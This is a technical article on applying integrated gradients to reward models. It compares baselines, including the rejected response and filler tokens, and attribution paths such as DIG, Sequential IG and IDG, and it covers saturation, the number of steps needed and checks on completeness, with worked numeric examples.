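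The results are less encouraging when pairs are poorly matched. Zhuo and Ge (2024) report in *IG²* that randomly sampled images of another class make noisy baselines because they are unrelated to the image being explained. They also show that pixels matching the baseline get zero attribution, as shared words do. In their example, IG with a black baseline ignores the black pixels on a Doberman and credits the white background. They instead build a baseline by changing the image step by step until its internal representation resembles that of the other class. For text, the same procedure would produce embeddings that match no actual words, which gives up the main advantage of using the rejected response as a baseline.

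A baseline used in pathology is even more similar to the rejected response. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain tumor classifications using tissue patches from tumor-free slides as the baseline. They found that zero vectors could have unintended meanings and that the dataset average favored the more common class. Their method also replaces the model's output with its squared distance from the baseline's output. For a reward model, the attributions would sum to the squared margin, 0.64 in the running example, whichever response was the baseline. Ordinary IG is preferable here because the squared total would no longer show which response scored higher.

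### What rewriting experiments show about margins

None of the image results involves a reward model. The closest evidence that does comes from rewriting responses and rescoring them, which needs no blended embeddings. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make the chosen response worse and the rejected one better on each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness and clarity. They checked which changes reversed the preferences of three small reward models. On two datasets of short responses, they found rewrites of each response that reversed the preference for 69% and 80% of the pairs, compared with 33% on a third dataset with much longer responses. Two comparison methods never exceeded 26%.

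A margin may not show why a reward model prefers one response to another. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, two reward models both preferred a response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. Making this response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive was enough to reverse the first model's preference, while only changes in sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a better basis.

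In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose specific behaviors that might explain a margin. They tested each proposal by adding the behavior to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. On one reward model, both changes moved the score in the predicted direction for only 48% of the best explainer's proposals, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for Jiang and colleagues' method.

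The two directions can also give very different numbers. For the question of how many legs a MacBook has, an answer that it has none scored 3.61 and an answer that it has four scored −3.13. He and colleagues tested three behaviors:

| Behavior | Added to the lower-scored answer | Removed from the higher-scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly explains what the object is | +1.46 | −2.29 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.56 | −0.33 |
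| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |

The margin is 6.73, but the additions sum to 12.76 and the removals to only 3.31 in absolute value. A likely reason is that any one of several additions can correct the wrong answer, while the right answer stays correct if any one of them is removed. With the rejected response as the baseline, IG's token attributions would have to sum to exactly 6.73, so they can't match both columns. A reviewer should not read them as predictions of what either edit would do.

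### Does the result explain the response or the pair?

A reasonable objection to this baseline is that the attributions depend on both responses, while the reviewer often wants to know about the chosen one. If both responses open with the same flattering phrase, the phrase gets zero attribution. If only the chosen response has the phrase, it could get a large positive attribution, even though the chosen response and the reward model haven't changed.

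The usual reply is that preference data supports only comparisons. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that a reward score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. Models with a meaningful zero, such as Rho and Lee's, are exceptions. A filler baseline still compares the response with another text, one that no annotator judged.

This reply is convincing about the total, but it does not make the particular rejected response a good baseline. In many datasets, that response is just the other answer an annotator happened to see. A reviewer with several responses to the same prompt can run IG on one of them, using each of the others as a baseline, and average the attributions. These then sum to the response's score minus the average score of the others. If the baselines are all the responses in a GRPO group, including the response itself (which contributes zero), the total is the response's score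 minus the group mean. When the reward model's score is the only reward, this difference is the numerator of GRPO's advantage.

Averaging over several rejected responses makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but independently sampled responses rarely align well. In that case, it is more practical to run integrated gradients on each response with a filler baseline, take the difference between the two runs, and report the residual for each pair. When one response is a light edit of the other, the rejected response is the better baseline because few words need aligning and both ends of the path are real answers.

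## Choosing the path between baseline and response

The baseline determines the attributions' total, and the path determines how that total is divided among the tokens. The default path is a straight line, which moves every embedding at once. Researchers have proposed several alternatives for language models, mainly because the points on that line don't correspond to any text. The evidence for these alternatives is weaker than it looks, and none of it comes from reward models.

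### One total, many splits

Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any path with $\gamma(0)=B$ and $\gamma(1)=E$. A path method gives token $i$ the attribution

$$A_i^{\gamma}=\sum_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial R(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,\gamma_{i,k}'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

IG moves every coordinate from the baseline to the response at constant speed. The attributions sum to $R(E)-R(B)$ for every path, but individual attributions can differ between paths.

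For $R(u,v)=uv$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the gradient for $u$ is $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is $u$. If the path changes $u$ first, $u$ gets no attribution because its gradient is zero while $v$ is 0. The path then changes $v$ with $u$ already at 1, so $v$ gets the full attribution of 1.

| Path | Attribution of $u$ | Attribution of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ |
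| $u$ first, then $v$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ first, then $u$ | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ up to 2, then $u$, then $v$ back to 1 | 2 | −1 |

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, depict the attributions for this function as areas. With $u$ on the horizontal axis, $u$ gets the area under the path and $v$ gets the area above it. The curve $v=u^2$ gives $u$ a third of the point and $v$ two thirds.

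Reward models will have similar joint effects wherever one word changes the meaning of another, as "not" does with "safe". If only one token differs between the baseline and the input, integrated gradients attributes the whole score difference to that token on any path that leaves the other tokens unchanged. The choice of path therefore matters less when the baseline and input differ by only a few tokens.

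### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues justified path methods with a theorem from economics, which Friedman proved in 2004, about dividing the cost of a shared project among its users. The theorem covers smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall as demand grows, and it allows only non-negative shares. It concerns three axioms:

- Completeness.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
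- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.

Under those conditions, a method satisfies all three axioms if and only if it follows a monotone path, on which no coordinate reverses direction, or averages over several such paths.

Reward scores don't meet the conditions, because they fall as well as rise and a harmful token needs a negative attribution. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the theorem does not apply to neural networks unchanged. Once negative attributions are allowed, non-monotone paths such as the last one in the table also satisfy the axioms. They restore the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the score never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. The last path in the table violates this axiom because it gives $v$ an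 attribution of −1, even though raising $u$ or $v$ never lowers $uv$ here.

Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to single out the straight line. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and both have the same baseline value and the same final value, they should get equal attributions. Lerma and Lucas point out that this rule doesn't apply when the two inputs start or end at different values, so a path can bend in those cases and still obey it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) rule out such paths by also requiring that attributions stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for all endpoints, and the straight line is the only single monotone path that qualifies.

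The word "single" matters because averaging over all orders in which the inputs can move gives Shapley values, which also satisfy these axioms. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, rising from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, IG gave the whole point to $x_1$, while Shapley values gave ½ to each input. The minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have moved, so the input that moves last gets the whole point, and each input moves last in one of the two orders.

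The two methods also differ on $u^2v$ at $(1,1)$, where IG gives ⅔ to $u$ and ⅓ to $v$, and Shapley values again give ½ to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer IG's answer for functions of this kind because it gives more credit to an input with a larger exponent. But removing either input reduces the score to zero, so someone who cares about the effect of removing inputs could reasonably prefer equal shares.

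The symmetry argument for the straight line is weak for a reward model, because embedding coordinates in a trained transformer are almost never interchangeable. A more practical argument is that the straight line is simple and doesn't favor any token by moving it before the others. Despite their counterexample, Lerma and Lucas see no reason to replace it without a specific justification.

### Blended embeddings correspond to no text

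Points partway along a straight path usually match no token in the vocabulary. The model wasn't trained on them, so its gradients there are extrapolations. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) measures the problem by the average distance from each point on the path to the nearest real word, but distance alone doesn't show that the attributions are worse.

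*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) has more direct evidence, from decoder-style language models. It examined gradients along a straight path from zero embeddings. Near the zero end, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. The paper attributes this to the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the start of a text. Farther along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

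It then replaced the highest-ranked tokens with padding and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. For Llama 3.2 3B on a set of narrative passages, the summary score (higher is better) was 0.77 for IG and 1.32 for a single gradient multiplied by the input. For the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, the two methods scored nearly the same, although IG took about 20 times as much computation.

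These results are a reason for caution with reward models built on the same model families. But they don't test signed attributions, because *Jacobian Scopes* ranks tokens by the norm of their contributions. Zero is also an unusually difficult baseline for these models, which rescale embeddings in a way that makes gradients steep near zero. Other baselines may cause less trouble, and *GrAInS* found IG more reliable than plain gradients.

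When tokens move from baseline to response one at a time, each token's attribution is the score after its move minus the score before it, so the scores of blended embeddings don't affect the result. The result instead depends on the order in which the tokens move, as with prefix-by-prefix scoring, and on the scores of responses that are part text and part filler.

### Discretized IG: stepping through neighboring words

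Sanyal and Ren's method, Discretized IG (DIG), bends the path so that it passes close to real words. For each token, it works from the word toward the baseline:

1. Find the words nearest to the current word in the embedding table.
2. Adjust each neighbor so that every coordinate lies between the current word's value and the baseline's. If a coordinate is outside that range, reset it to a point $1/m$ of the way from the current word to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
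3. Pick the neighbor that needed the smallest adjustment, and use its adjusted version as the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from that neighbor until the path has enough points.

Suppose the word is at $(2, 1)$, the baseline is at $(0, 0)$ and $m=10$. A neighbor at $(1.5, 1.3)$ keeps its first coordinate, but its second is out of range and becomes 0.9, so the next point is $(1.5, 0.9)$. A variant of the method picks the neighbor with the most coordinates already in range.

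Like IG, DIG needs one gradient per step. It also needs a search for neighbors, most of which a developer can do once for the whole vocabulary. Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of movie reviews, using padding as the baseline. They report that it beat IG and the other comparison methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

DIG is complete in theory because it approximates a path integral, but its steps are uneven jumps, and gradients at a few points give a poor estimate of the change in score between them. The path can also double back. In the example, the next search starts from the neighbor's original position, $(1.5, 1.3)$, so the second coordinate could go from 0.9 back up to 1.2. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured median completeness gaps of 30% to 110% for DIG. On a total of 1.5 points, a 30% gap is 0.45 points, enough to obscure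 the contribution of a short phrase.

### Uniform Discretized IG and the effect of the filler

Sinha Roy and Kundu's Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG) keeps the path closer to the straight line. It places equally spaced points on the line, looks for real words near each point, picks one by either of DIG's rules, and adjusts its coordinates as DIG does. It takes more computation than IG or DIG because it runs a new search around every point. The median completeness gap falls to between 15% and 31%, which is still large.

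UDIG outperformed both IG and DIG on most measures, but it also used mask rather than padding as the filler. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on SST2 (higher is better).

| Method | Filler | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | 0.248 | 0.237 |
| DIG | Padding | 0.310 | 0.292 |
| UDIG | Mask | 0.389 | 0.293 |
| DIG | Mask | 0.384 | 0.287 |
| IG | Mask | 0.445 | 0.345 |
| Sequential IG | Mask | 0.473 | 0.392 |

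The padding results come from Sanyal and Ren, the UDIG result from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the other three rows from Enguehard, who also introduced Sequential IG. Comparisons between the papers are safer for DistilBERT than for BERT. Gradient times input, which needs no baseline, scores 0.112 on DistilBERT in both Sanyal and Ren's results and Enguehard's. On BERT, it scores 0.168 in Sanyal and Ren's results and 0.092 in Enguehard's, so something other than the baseline differs between their BERT experiments.

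DIG does better than IG when the filler is padding, but IG does better when it is mask. Enguehard found the same advantage for IG with mask on comprehensiveness, across all nine combinations of model and dataset. Plain IG from a mask baseline also scores higher than UDIG, so much of UDIG's apparent advantage may come from the filler. Enguehard also found that the path doesn't need to be monotone to score well.

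Keeping the path near real words may help less than expected because all the tokens still move together. Each token may be close to some word, but those words need not form a sensible sentence. Enguehard tried a different approach for this reason.

### Sequential IG: one token at a time, with the rest in place

Sequential IG gives each token its own baseline, which is the full text with only that token replaced by a filler. It then runs ordinary IG along the straight line from there to the input. Enguehard finally divides the scores by their overall norm, which doesn't affect the ranking. Before that division, completeness within each run gives

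$$A_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the filler. This is the drop in score from replacing token $i$, the same quantity that Wu and colleagues approximate with a single gradient. A reviewer who wants only one number per token can therefore skip the integration. For a 200-token response, 201 forward passes give the exact answer, whereas Sequential IG with 10 steps takes 2,000 forward and backward passes and gives an approximation.

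When tokens are replaced one at a time, their attributions may not sum to the score difference between the full response and the filler, so completeness doesn't hold across tokens. In the two-token example, with $R(u,v)=3uv-4v^2+0.5$ and an input of $u=2$, $v=1$, replacing the first token with zero lowers the score by 6 and replacing the second lowers it by 2. These sum to 8, but the whole response scores only 2 points more than the filler, because each token gets full credit for the joint term $3uv$. Redundant tokens can instead get too little credit. If a response contains two warnings and either one is enough, removing one doesn't change the score, so both get zero.

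Enguehard measured this for BERT on SST2. With 50 steps, the sum missed the true difference by 4.82 for Sequential IG and by 0.304 for IG. Using 250 steps reduced IG's error to 0.055, but extra steps can't correct Sequential IG's error because it isn't numerical.

Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations. It takes IG's compute multiplied by the number of tokens, and 2,000 long reviews took about five days with BERT on one modest graphics card. With equal compute, it still scored higher, at 0.373 with 10 steps per token against 0.352 for IG with 250 steps. But comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words, which Sequential IG measures directly for each word, so the test favors it.

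For autoregressive models, Enguehard suggests keeping earlier tokens in place and masking later ones. If filler tokens replace the later ones, the attributions again sum to the full score minus the filler's score, because each run starts where the previous one ended. The method then becomes a path method and depends on left-to-right order in the same way as prefix-by-prefix scoring.

### Newer paths and weightings

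Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved away from searching for nearby words. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but samples baselines at random along it and averages the results. The paper proves that this equals a single IG run with weighted gradients. If the sampling is uniform, the gradient at $\alpha$ gets weight $\alpha$, so points near the original baseline count least. The method takes the same amount of compute as IG.

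The attributions then sum to the input's score minus the average score along the path. In the two-token example, IG gives 3 and −1, while this method gives 2 and −0.67, which sum to 1.33. That total is harder to interpret than IG's because it compares the response with a range of blended embeddings.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third, and they confirm this on three simple functions. But the attributions shrink too. Where the gradient is constant, they halve, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution. The method reduces relative noise only if enough of the score change happens near the input. In the two-token example, where the gradients grow steadily along the path, relative noise falls by about 13%.

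*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution. Its method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution over possible inputs, gradually narrows it around the real one, and attributes the change in the model's expected output. Murphy and Shrestha designed it to reduce a problem they call shadows. In a two-dimensional test, they moved a bump in the function around a circle, far from the input. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight-line path, while Reveal-IG's changed less.

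Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every measure Murphy and Shrestha report for two image classifiers, using 50 steps with 10 samples each. They also tested it on tabular data, but not on text. Their image version adds random noise to pixels. The equivalent for text would add noise to embeddings, and the noisy embeddings still wouldn't match any words. Completeness holds for the expected output, so if some noise remains at the end of the path, the attributions won't sum exactly to the real score difference.

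Geodesic IG, proposed by Salek and Enguehard (2025) in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, fits reward models less well. It looks for a path that avoids steep gradients, and Salek and Enguehard want the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute difference in output. Together with completeness, this would force all attributions to have the same sign. If a good response scored above the baseline, a harmful sentence in it could not receive a negative attribution. With the path formula given above, some scores also cannot meet the condition. If $R=3u-v$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives attributions of 3 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 4, although the score changes by only 2. Salek and Enguehard tested the method on synthetic data and images, where it did better than IG.

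*FRInGe* (2026) changes the reference point along with the path. It starts where the model's output distribution has maximum entropy, which for a classifier means that every class is equally likely. A raw reward score is a single number and has no such distribution. The Bradley-Terry probability has maximum entropy at 0.5, but that only means the two responses have equal scores.

### Averaging over several baselines

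Averaging IG over several rejected responses, as described earlier, is one case of expected gradients. This method, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), keeps the straight line but draws the baselines $B$ from a distribution $D$, usually the training data. As Lundstrom and colleagues show, completeness then takes the form

$$\sum_i A_i=R(E)-\mathbb{E}_{B\sim D}[R(B)].$$

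If a response scores 2.4 and three alternatives score 1.6, 0.4 and −0.5, the average alternative scores 0.5 and the attributions sum to 1.9. This total is how far the response scores above the average of the chosen set, so a report should list what was in the set. If the set contains other responses to the same prompt, the total compares the response with plausible answers. With a mixture of padding, zero and vocabulary-mean fillers, the comparison is with the average of three artificial inputs, none of which necessarily means "no content".

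Averaging attributions over several baselines is different from averaging the baseline embeddings and running IG once. For example, if the score is $v^2$ and the input is $v=1$, the attribution total is 0 from a baseline of either −1 or 1, so the average is also 0. From the mean baseline, $v=0$, the total is 1. A vocabulary-mean filler therefore can't replace averaging attributions over many real tokens.

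Running IG in full for every baseline takes many gradient computations. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to draw one baseline and one random position on its path for each gradient, then average the results. A hundred gradients can then cover a hundred baselines. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With a handful of baselines, separate IG runs are better because each has its own completeness check.

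Separate runs also show disagreement that the average hides. If a flattering phrase has attributions of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4 against three alternatives, the average is 0.4, even though the attribution against the third is negative. Averaging doesn't make the blended embeddings any more realistic.

### When to leave the straight line

None of the papers that introduced these methods tested them on a reward model. The evidence for DIG, UDIG and Sequential IG comes from encoder models, mostly classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. Wu and colleagues, *Grad2Reward* and Nadaf worked on reward scores but used other methods.

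The straight line is therefore still the best default. DIG and UDIG take more computation, leave large completeness gaps and have no clear advantage when compared with the straight line using the same filler. Replacing a word and rescoring the response is a more direct way than any path to find out what would happen without that word, as long as the reviewer doesn't present the results as shares of a total. Whether to use paths and weightings designed to counter saturation is a separate question that depends on where along the line the score changes.

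Before relying on a split, a reviewer can check how much it depends on the path by dividing the response into two blocks, such as the flattering opening and everything else. This takes two extra scores, one for the opening with the rest as filler and one for the rest with the opening as filler. In the running example, the filler scores 0.9 and the full response 2.4. Suppose the opening alone scores 1.2 and the rest alone 1.5. The opening then contributes 0.3 points if it replaces its filler first and 0.9 if it does so last. The straight line's 0.6 is one reasonable figure among several, so the report should give the range with it. If both orders gave about 0.6, the reviewer could be more confident that the figure isn't just a result of the chosen path.

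## Saturation, long responses and the number of steps

A computer can evaluate the reward model at only a limited number of points along any path. If the score changes abruptly between two of those points, the attributions can be badly wrong. If the score stays flat for most of the path, the flat part can still strongly influence the heatmap. Both problems can get worse as responses get longer.

### Flat stretches and the gradients in them

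A small function shows why IG integrates at all:

$$F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero. A single-gradient estimate therefore gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ raised the output from 0 to 1. On the IG path, $x=2\alpha$, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use the same example but give IG's result as 2, which completeness rules out.) A reward model would saturate like this if, say, three polite phrases earned as much as thirty.

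In this example the flat stretch adds nothing because its gradients are exactly zero, but in real networks they usually aren't. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues split the IG path at the point where the score had completed 90% of its change and computed attributions for each part separately. They used 2,500 images, three image classifiers and 200 steps.

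| Classifier | Average position of the cut | Size of flat part's attributions relative to rising part's |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The last column gives the ratio of the norm of the flat part's attributions to the norm of the other part's. The flat part accounted for only 10% of the score change, but its attributions were larger. With the cut at 99%, the ratio was still 1.57 for Inception-v3 but fell to 0.76 for VGG-19.

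The flat part can have a small total but a large norm because its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the rising part gives two tokens 0.80 and 0.55, and the flat part gives them 1.65 and −1.50. The full attributions are 2.45 and −0.95, which correctly sum to 1.5. But the second token's attribution is negative only because of the flat part, where the score rose by just 0.15.

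Attributions from the rising part also did better in tests. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and, in a separate run, the lowest-ranked, then measured the area between the two score curves. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the rising part, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the flat part. The order was the same for the other two classifiers, and the rising part's attributions changed least when the researchers added noise to the image.

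For reward models, this is indirect evidence. A token's attribution is a sum over thousands of embedding dimensions, so some of the cancelling happens within each token and doesn't show in a heatmap. A reward score can also overshoot its final value. If it rises from 0.9 to 3.0 and then drops to 2.4, the 90% cut comes at 2.25, during the rise. The part treated as flat then contains a rise of 0.75 and a drop of 0.6, and discarding it would hide whatever caused the drop.

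### Weighting gradients by the change in score

Instead of cutting the path, Walker and colleagues multiply each gradient by the slope of the score at that point. Writing $g(\alpha)$ for the score along the path, as in the proof of completeness, their method is

$$\mathrm{IDG}_{i,k}=(e_{i,k}-b_{i,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial R}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) gives a weight near zero to flat stretches of the path, where the model's output barely changes. In tests on 5,000 images and three classifiers, IDG beat ordinary IG and three other path methods in all twelve comparisons. For ResNet101, it lowered the score on a deletion test (lower is better) from IG's 0.181 to 0.108.

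The weighting causes trouble for reward scores, however. Adding up the formula over all tokens and dimensions gives

$$\sum_{i,k}\mathrm{IDG}_{i,k}=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha ,$$

which is generally not the score difference and is never negative. In the two-token example, where $g'(\alpha)=4\alpha$, the attributions are 8 and −2.67. They sum to 5.33, although the score rose by 2. If a response scores below its baseline, the total is still positive, because on a falling stretch the negative slope turns harmful contributions into positive ones. Walker and colleagues prove their method's formal properties only for outputs that never fall along the path, an assumption that a reward model can easily violate.

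As a control, Walker and colleagues also ran ordinary IG with the steps concentrated where a quick first pass showed the score changing. On ResNet101, this alone lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.146. If the steps are weighted correctly, moving them affects only numerical accuracy, so part of what looked like saturation was probably numerical error from having too few steps where the score changes.

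### Why longer responses need more steps

On an IG path all the tokens move together, so their effects arrive together. Suppose each of $n$ tokens has an embedding that is a single number, rising from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$R=\sigma(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n-10).$$

On the path, the sum of the tokens is $n\alpha$. With 20 tokens, the score climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over 22% of the path, centred on $\alpha=0.5$, and 20 steps are plenty. With 200 tokens, the score is

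$$g(\alpha)=\sigma\big(200(\alpha-0.05)\big),$$

and the same climb takes 2.2% of the path. The score still rises by 1.00 in total, but the computed total now depends on where the steps fall:

| Steps | Gradient taken at the right end of each step | Gradient taken at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 20 steps, one of the right endpoints falls exactly on the steepest point, where the slope is 50, and the sum applies that slope to a twentieth of the path. The midpoints fall on either side of the climb and miss most of it.

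These errors can change the ranking as well as the total. Suppose other tokens in the response raise the score steadily by 1.00 over the whole path. The two groups should get equal credit, but right-endpoint steps would give 2.50 to the first group and 1.00 to the second, and midpoint steps would give them 0.13 and 1.00.

Longer responses also leave less room for numerical error, because the average attribution per token shrinks while the error may not. If 1.5 points are spread over ten tokens, the average attribution is 0.15, and a completeness gap of 0.03 is minor. Over 200 tokens, the average falls to 0.0075, and the same gap equals the attributions of four average tokens.

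When the score changes smoothly, midpoints are a better choice than right endpoints. The right-endpoint sum is off by roughly $(g'(1)-g'(0))/2m$ for $m$ steps. With four steps in the two-token example, the error is $4/8=0.5$, which matches the earlier result of 2.5 instead of 2.0. Four midpoint steps give exactly 3 and −1 because the gradients in this example change at a constant rate.

Code that includes the gradients at both ends of the path should give each of those two half the weight of the others. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) prints a formula that adds $m+1$ gradients and divides by $m$. With a constant gradient and 20 steps, this formula would overstate every attribution by 5%.

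### Normalization near a zero baseline

Zero embeddings can create an abrupt change for a different reason. The following derivation uses only the arithmetic of the normalization layer and is not a measured result. Llama-type models use root-mean-square normalization, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. If a token's embedding has size $\rho$, its blend with a zero filler has size $\alpha\rho$. After normalization, apart from learned weights, the size is

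$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha\rho}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\rho^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

The slope at the baseline is $\rho/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which can be very large. Once $\alpha\rho$ is well above $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the size stays near 1 and further movement along the path changes almost nothing in the layer's output. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the point where the size reaches 0.9 depends heavily on $\rho$:

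| Embedding size $\rho$ | Position on the path where the normalized size reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.007 |

In the last row, the layer's output has almost finished changing long before the first of 20 steps, at $\alpha=0.05$. In the first row, the change is not concentrated near $\alpha=0$. A reviewer can tell which case applies by reading $\varepsilon$ from the model's configuration and measuring the response's embeddings.

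The score may keep changing after this jump because each block adds its output to the original embedding, which is still small at that point and grows steadily along the rest of the path. Later blocks therefore receive a changing mixture of the two.

A nonzero filler mostly avoids the problem. If the filler and token embeddings have equal length and are perpendicular, their blend never shrinks below about 71% of that length. The vocabulary mean probably falls between this case and a zero filler, since averaging many embeddings tends to produce a short vector.

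### Evidence from decoder language models

The token-replacement test in *Jacobian Scopes*, described earlier for padding, also had a version that replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros. Both versions used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, none of them a reward model, on 1,000 narrative passages and 1,000 German–English translations. The table shows the change in the correct word's log-probability for the larger models on the narrative passages, so a more negative result is better:

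| Model | Replacement | IG | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Padding | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Zeros | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Padding | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Zeros | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Padding | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Zeros | −1.50 | −1.70 |

Using zeros still leaves IG behind on Llama and Qwen, and puts it behind on Gemma too. On the translations, however, with zeros as the replacement, IG was the best method for Gemma-3 4B, at −1.34 compared with −1.17 for input times gradient.

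The paper's explanation for IG's weak results is that the attention sink distorts the gradients near the zero end of the path. In one example, a Llama model predicts the word "liberal". The gradient at the real input points to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence, but IG gives most of the credit to the opening words.

The attention sink probably explains some of the Llama result, but it doesn't explain why Qwen shows no loss. The test used only 20 right-endpoint steps, so numerical error may also have contributed. It also faded the whole text to zero, including the first token, where the sink forms. Holding the prompt fixed when explaining a reward model's score leaves that token intact, which should make the problem milder, though this is untested.

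### How many steps recent studies needed

Sundararajan and colleagues' range of 20 to 300 steps came from older and mostly smaller models, and recent work on decoder models has needed more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the end-of-sequence embedding as the baseline. The completeness gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen2.5 converged more slowly and less regularly, so they used 1,000 steps for it.

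Token rankings can settle in far fewer steps than attribution values do. This may explain why Qwen needed 1,000 steps but got a good result from 20 in *Jacobian Scopes*, which tested only the ranking. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model built much like a reward model, with a linear head that reads the last non-padding token of SmolLM3-3B. It used expected gradients to explain the model's credal width, a measure of uncertainty between 0 and 1. On four invented medical questions with a zero baseline, taking more samples left the token ranking almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.98, but the attribution values differed by 34% and their sum missed the true difference by 0.64.

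Achara and colleagues then ran full IG on one question with 128 other prompts as baselines. They used 512 steps for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This brought the average completeness gap to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025.

For a decoder-style reward model, 500 midpoint steps is a reasonable starting point. The right number depends on the model, the baseline and the response, so a reviewer has to measure it.

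### Checking a run

1. **Plot the score along the path.** This needs only forward passes, and 50 evenly spaced points are usually enough to show flat stretches and jumps. A few extra points below $\alpha=0.02$ will reveal a jump near the baseline. Miglani and colleagues also recommend plotting the size of the gradient, which shows whether a flat stretch is contributing much.
2. **Measure the completeness gap, in total and piece by piece.** Completeness holds on every part of the path. The contributions from $\alpha=0.2$ to 0.3, for instance, should sum to the change in score between those two points. This catches an error of +0.3 in one part that an error of −0.3 in another would hide.
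3. **Add steps where the score moves.** Bhat and Raychowdhury divide the path into equal intervals and allot steps in proportion to the square root of the score change in each. If the changes over four intervals are 1.21, 0.25, 0.04 and 0, then 180 steps split into 110, 50, 20 and 0. On an image classifier, their method needed 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps for the same gap. An interval with no net change still needs some steps, because large contributions may be cancelling there.
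4. **Double the steps and compare the attributions themselves.** Even within one interval, one token's attribution can be 0.2 too high and another's 0.2 too low. Achara and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between runs, a difference of at most 10% of the vector's length, and a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They describe these thresholds as working choices, not guarantees.
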